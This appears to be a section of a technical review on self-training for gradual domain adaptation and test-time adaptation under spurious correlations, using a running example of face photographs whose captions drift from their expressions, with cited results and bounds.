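*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analyses gradual self-training, a different way to use data that change over time. The algorithm begins with a classifier trained on labelled source data. At each later stage, the current classifier assigns pseudo-labels to that stage's unlabelled inputs, and a new classifier trained on these pseudo-labelled inputs replaces it for the next stage.

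The pseudo-labels have to be definite answers instead of probabilities. The old classifier already fits its own probabilities perfectly, so a new classifier trained on them need not differ from it. Training also has to include regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier can fit its data. On rotated digits, the algorithm reached 83.8% accuracy with both, 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with probabilities as labels.

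The theory requires each stage to be close to the one before. The Wasserstein-infinity distance measures how far inputs must move to turn one stage's inputs into the next stage's. It is the length of the longest single move, when the moves are chosen to make that length as short as possible. Kumar and colleagues compute this distance separately for each true label and call the larger value ρ. They assume that ρ is less than 1/R, where R is the largest allowed size of a linear classifier's weights. Training is meant to leave a margin of 1/R between the inputs and the decision boundary. Because ρ is smaller than this margin, an input outside the margin cannot cross the boundary in one stage.

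Under this and some other assumptions, the loss after one stage is at most

2/(1 − ρR) × (previous loss) + α* + c/√n,

where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can achieve on the new data, n is the number of unlabelled inputs, and c does not depend on n. The first factor is at least 2, and it compounds. After ten stages, the bound multiplies the starting loss by at least 2¹¹, or 2,048, so a loss of 0.01% could grow to about 20%. This growth is not just an artefact of the proof, since there are data sets on which the loss does grow exponentially.

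In practice, errors often accumulate much more slowly. One experiment rotated digits gradually from 0 to 60 degrees. Another classified school portraits by gender, with source photographs from 1905 to 1935 and target photographs from 1969 to 1973.

| Training | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final stage | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all stages pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
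| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Later work improved the theory. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that grows linearly with the number of stages. After T stages, the error exceeds the source error by at most an amount of order

TΔ + T/√n,

plus a smaller term, where Δ is the average distance between successive stages. Their analysis also allows distances that depend on how many inputs move, as well as how far. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) presents the same kind of improvement.

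### Why a slowly rising share is still a large shift

In the ten-month example, the mix rate rises by only one point a month, but the shift is not gradual when measured by the largest change any one photograph must undergo. To turn month 1's smiling faces into month 2's, 1% of them would have to change their caption from HAPPY to SAD. That is a complete change of caption, however few photographs make it, so by this measure a rise of one point is about as large a shift as a rise of 50 points.

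Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change by keeping the upright source digits and the heavily rotated target digits but removing the intermediate angles. Instead, the share of heavily rotated digits rose by five percentage points at each of 20 stages. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for self-training directly on the target, a difference well within the variation between runs. The experiment concerns unfamiliar images rather than two conflicting concepts, but its failure comes from the same property of the shift. A rising share doesn't provide the intermediate images that gradual rotation does, which the previous classifier can mostly label correctly at each stage.

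Wang and colleagues note that a few outlying inputs can make the Wasserstein-infinity distance very large while other distances stay small. In the example, their simplest alternative multiplies the share of photographs that move by how far they move, so each month's shift is only 1% of a full change of caption. The improved bound is therefore much less pessimistic about such data.

The bound on average error can still hold if a classifier gets every decorrelated photograph wrong. If the intended concept is expression, a caption classifier that never changes makes no errors on the source data but gets all the decorrelated photographs wrong, which are 10% of month 10's photographs. Any valid bound that covers this classifier has to allow its error to rise by ten percentage points.

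### Pseudo-labels that favour the shortcut

Self-training can also make the original problem worse. Suppose the source classifier has learned to classify by caption. It confidently gives a smiling face captioned SAD the label 0, and the next classifier trains on that label. These pseudo-labels fit only the caption, whereas the source labels fit both concepts equally well. Over ten months, the algorithm would produce 550 labels that contradict the expression.

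Kumar and colleagues discard the least confident 10% of predictions at each stage in their main experiments, but this filter would not solve the problem. A caption classifier has high confidence on decorrelated photographs, so they stay in the training data with the wrong labels. A classifier that uses a blend of the two concepts is likely to have low confidence on decorrelated photographs, and the filter could remove them all because they never make up more than 10% of a month's photographs.

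Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a related procedure in which a weaker model labels data for a stronger one. They varied the share of exceptions to the correlation on Waterbirds and three other image data sets. When the weaker model had trained on data with few or no exceptions, the stronger model's improvement over it shrank as exceptions in the unlabelled data rose towards 50%. A higher share of exceptions is useful to a diversification method, but here it meant more of the weaker model's labels were unreliable.

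Liu, Dong and Lei improved most results by retraining the stronger model on its most confident predictions. When the unlabelled data were balanced, part of the benefit came from filtering out many of the exceptions, which a method for separating concepts needs to keep. More recent work on gradual adaptation also relies on pseudo-labels. In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025), the model from the previous stage labels the data for each new stage.

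### When self-training can remove a shortcut

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that self-training can work for a linear classifier that adds a score from the intended feature to a score from a spurious one. In the target data, the spurious feature is noise unrelated to the label. Training rewards confident predictions on unlabelled inputs. If the intended feature already makes most predictions confident, noise in the total score lowers this reward on average, so training reduces the weight on the spurious feature to almost zero.

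The starting classifier has to rely substantially on the intended feature and only a little on the spurious one. Otherwise, the effect can reverse. If the classifier ignores the intended feature, it can become more confident only by putting more weight on the spurious one.

Chen and colleagues found in experiments with neural networks that self-training could either raise or lower accuracy. On CelebA portraits, where hair colour and gender were completely correlated in the source data but not in the target data, self-training raised accuracy on gender from 81% to 88%. On coloured digits, it raised accuracy from 82% to 91% when colour matched the digit with probability 0.95 in the source data. When that probability was 0.97, the starting classifier was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered this to 67%. The CelebA result is encouraging because it shows that, even under complete correlation,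 a network can initially favour the intended concept enough for self-training to help.

However, the proof does not cover any of the ten months. It assumes that the spurious feature is independent of the label in the target data, which for balanced captions and expressions means a mix rate of 50%. A small calculation shows why this matters. Let a classifier give weight a to expression and a smaller weight c to caption, with each concept coded as +1 or −1. The training loss that Chen and colleagues analyse is then

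(1 − r) × exp(−(a + c)) + r × exp(−(a − c)),

where r is the mix rate. If a stays fixed and c starts near zero, training moves c towards

½ × ln[(1 − r)/r].

This value is zero at a mix rate of 50%, 1.1 at 10% and 2.3 at 1%. At low mix rates, captions usually agree with expressions, so relying on both makes most predictions more confident. If a is below the value in the formula, c keeps rising until it exceeds a, and the classifier then labels decorrelated photographs by their captions.

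To avoid this, the starting classifier must be about 91% confident based on the expression alone in month 1, and at least 75% confident in month 10. Self-training is therefore most likely to favour the shortcut when decorrelated inputs are rarest.

### Adapting a model during deployment

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. Many versions make the model's predictions more confident by minimising entropy, which can strengthen its reliance on a shortcut. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that in the worst group of Waterbirds, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. Tent, an entropy-based method, lowered worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 54.1% on Waterbirds and from 20.1% to 9.8% on coloured digits.

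The same paper introduces DeYO, which cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and checks how much the model's confidence drops. A large drop suggests that the prediction depended on an object's shape, and DeYO trains only on such images. It reached 73.9% on Waterbirds and 67.4% on coloured digits. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports further gains in average accuracy, of 4.54% on coloured digits and 1.37% on Waterbirds. But DeYO relies on its designers' assumption that shape is the intended concept. In the faces example, shuffling patches would damage both the smile and the word, so it would not show which one the classifier uses.

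A newer method is closer to diversification. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on blurred photographs with different random seeds. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Their method adapts several copies of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals. It discourages the copies from becoming alike and combines their predictions. This made adaptation to image corruptions more stable. If two concepts conflict, combining the predictions would not show which one the developer meant, although a person could in principle choose between the copies instead.

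Results on corrupted images may not carry over to changing correlations. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), which studies a widely used image-text model, finds that no approach is best for every kind of shift. Adapting normalisation layers works well for corruptions but helps less with more abstract changes. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) treats a few unusual inputs in a batch and a changed correlation as separate problems, but both occur together in the early months of the example.

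*Beyond Invariance* (2022) comes closer to varying the mix rate. It changes the correlation between digits and colours from completely positive to completely negative in steps of five percentage points, and estimates the new proportions from 64 or 512 unlabelled images. But 5% of the source data are exceptions to the correlation, so the classifier can learn from all the combinations in advance. The paper also tests each correlation separately, not as a stage in a stream.

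None of these studies tests DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on a stream with a rising mix rate, and there may be no published test of that kind. Daniels and colleagues trained separate models at each of their five mix rates.

### When to act

The ten decorrelated photographs in month 1 can help immediately if the developer already has heads that separate the concepts, perhaps from another site with more varied data. Ranking photographs by how much the heads disagree should bring some of the ten to the top, and one correct label is then enough to choose a head. The ten can also help if a person recognises the conflict and labels them as exceptions for the source data. In Marty and colleagues' compression model, identifying 10 exceptions among 10,000 source photographs takes about 114 bits, while identifying 100 takes about 808. Ten exceptions are therefore enough only if the intended concept is not much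 more complex than the shortcut.

If the developer still has to train the heads, the early photographs are mainly worth storing for later training. The next table shows two problems with training too soon. The third column gives the smallest share of pseudo-labels that would be wrong if ACE used its full 10% bound on that month's data, with batches of 64 and decorrelated photographs split evenly. The last column is for a new head that gets every decorrelated photograph right. It gives the error rate on aligned photographs at which this head would make as many mistakes as a caption classifier.

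| Month | Decorrelated photographs | Wrong pseudo-labels, at least | Break-even error on aligned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 70 | 35% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 19% | 11.1% |

In month 1, a head that misclassified 2% of aligned photographs would make about 20 mistakes, twice as many as the caption classifier. A lower bound would reduce the number of wrong pseudo-labels, but before month 4 any correct bound is too low for these quotas. In month 10, the mix rate first reaches the lowest value at which the controlled experiments succeeded.

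Waiting also lets errors accumulate, since a caption classifier would mislabel 150 photographs by the end of month 5 and 550 by the end of month 10. If each of those mistakes is ten times as serious as a mistake on an aligned photograph, the break-even error in month 1 rises from 1% to about 10%. A developer watching for measurement tampering might therefore reasonably act much earlier than one sorting portraits.

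The developer could act early without replacing the classifier by training provisional heads and using them only to flag photographs for a person to check. A false disagreement would then waste some of that person's time but not change any output. Each month, the person could inspect 20 photographs chosen at random from the 50 with the highest disagreement. In month 1, at most 10 of the 50 are decorrelated, so the person would find about four on average even with a perfect ranking. By month 5, all 50 could be decorrelated. A rising count would be a sign that it is time to train new heads on the stored photographs. A count that stayed near zero could also mean that the heads are missing the decorrelated photographs, so the person should check a few photographs picked regardless of disagreement too.
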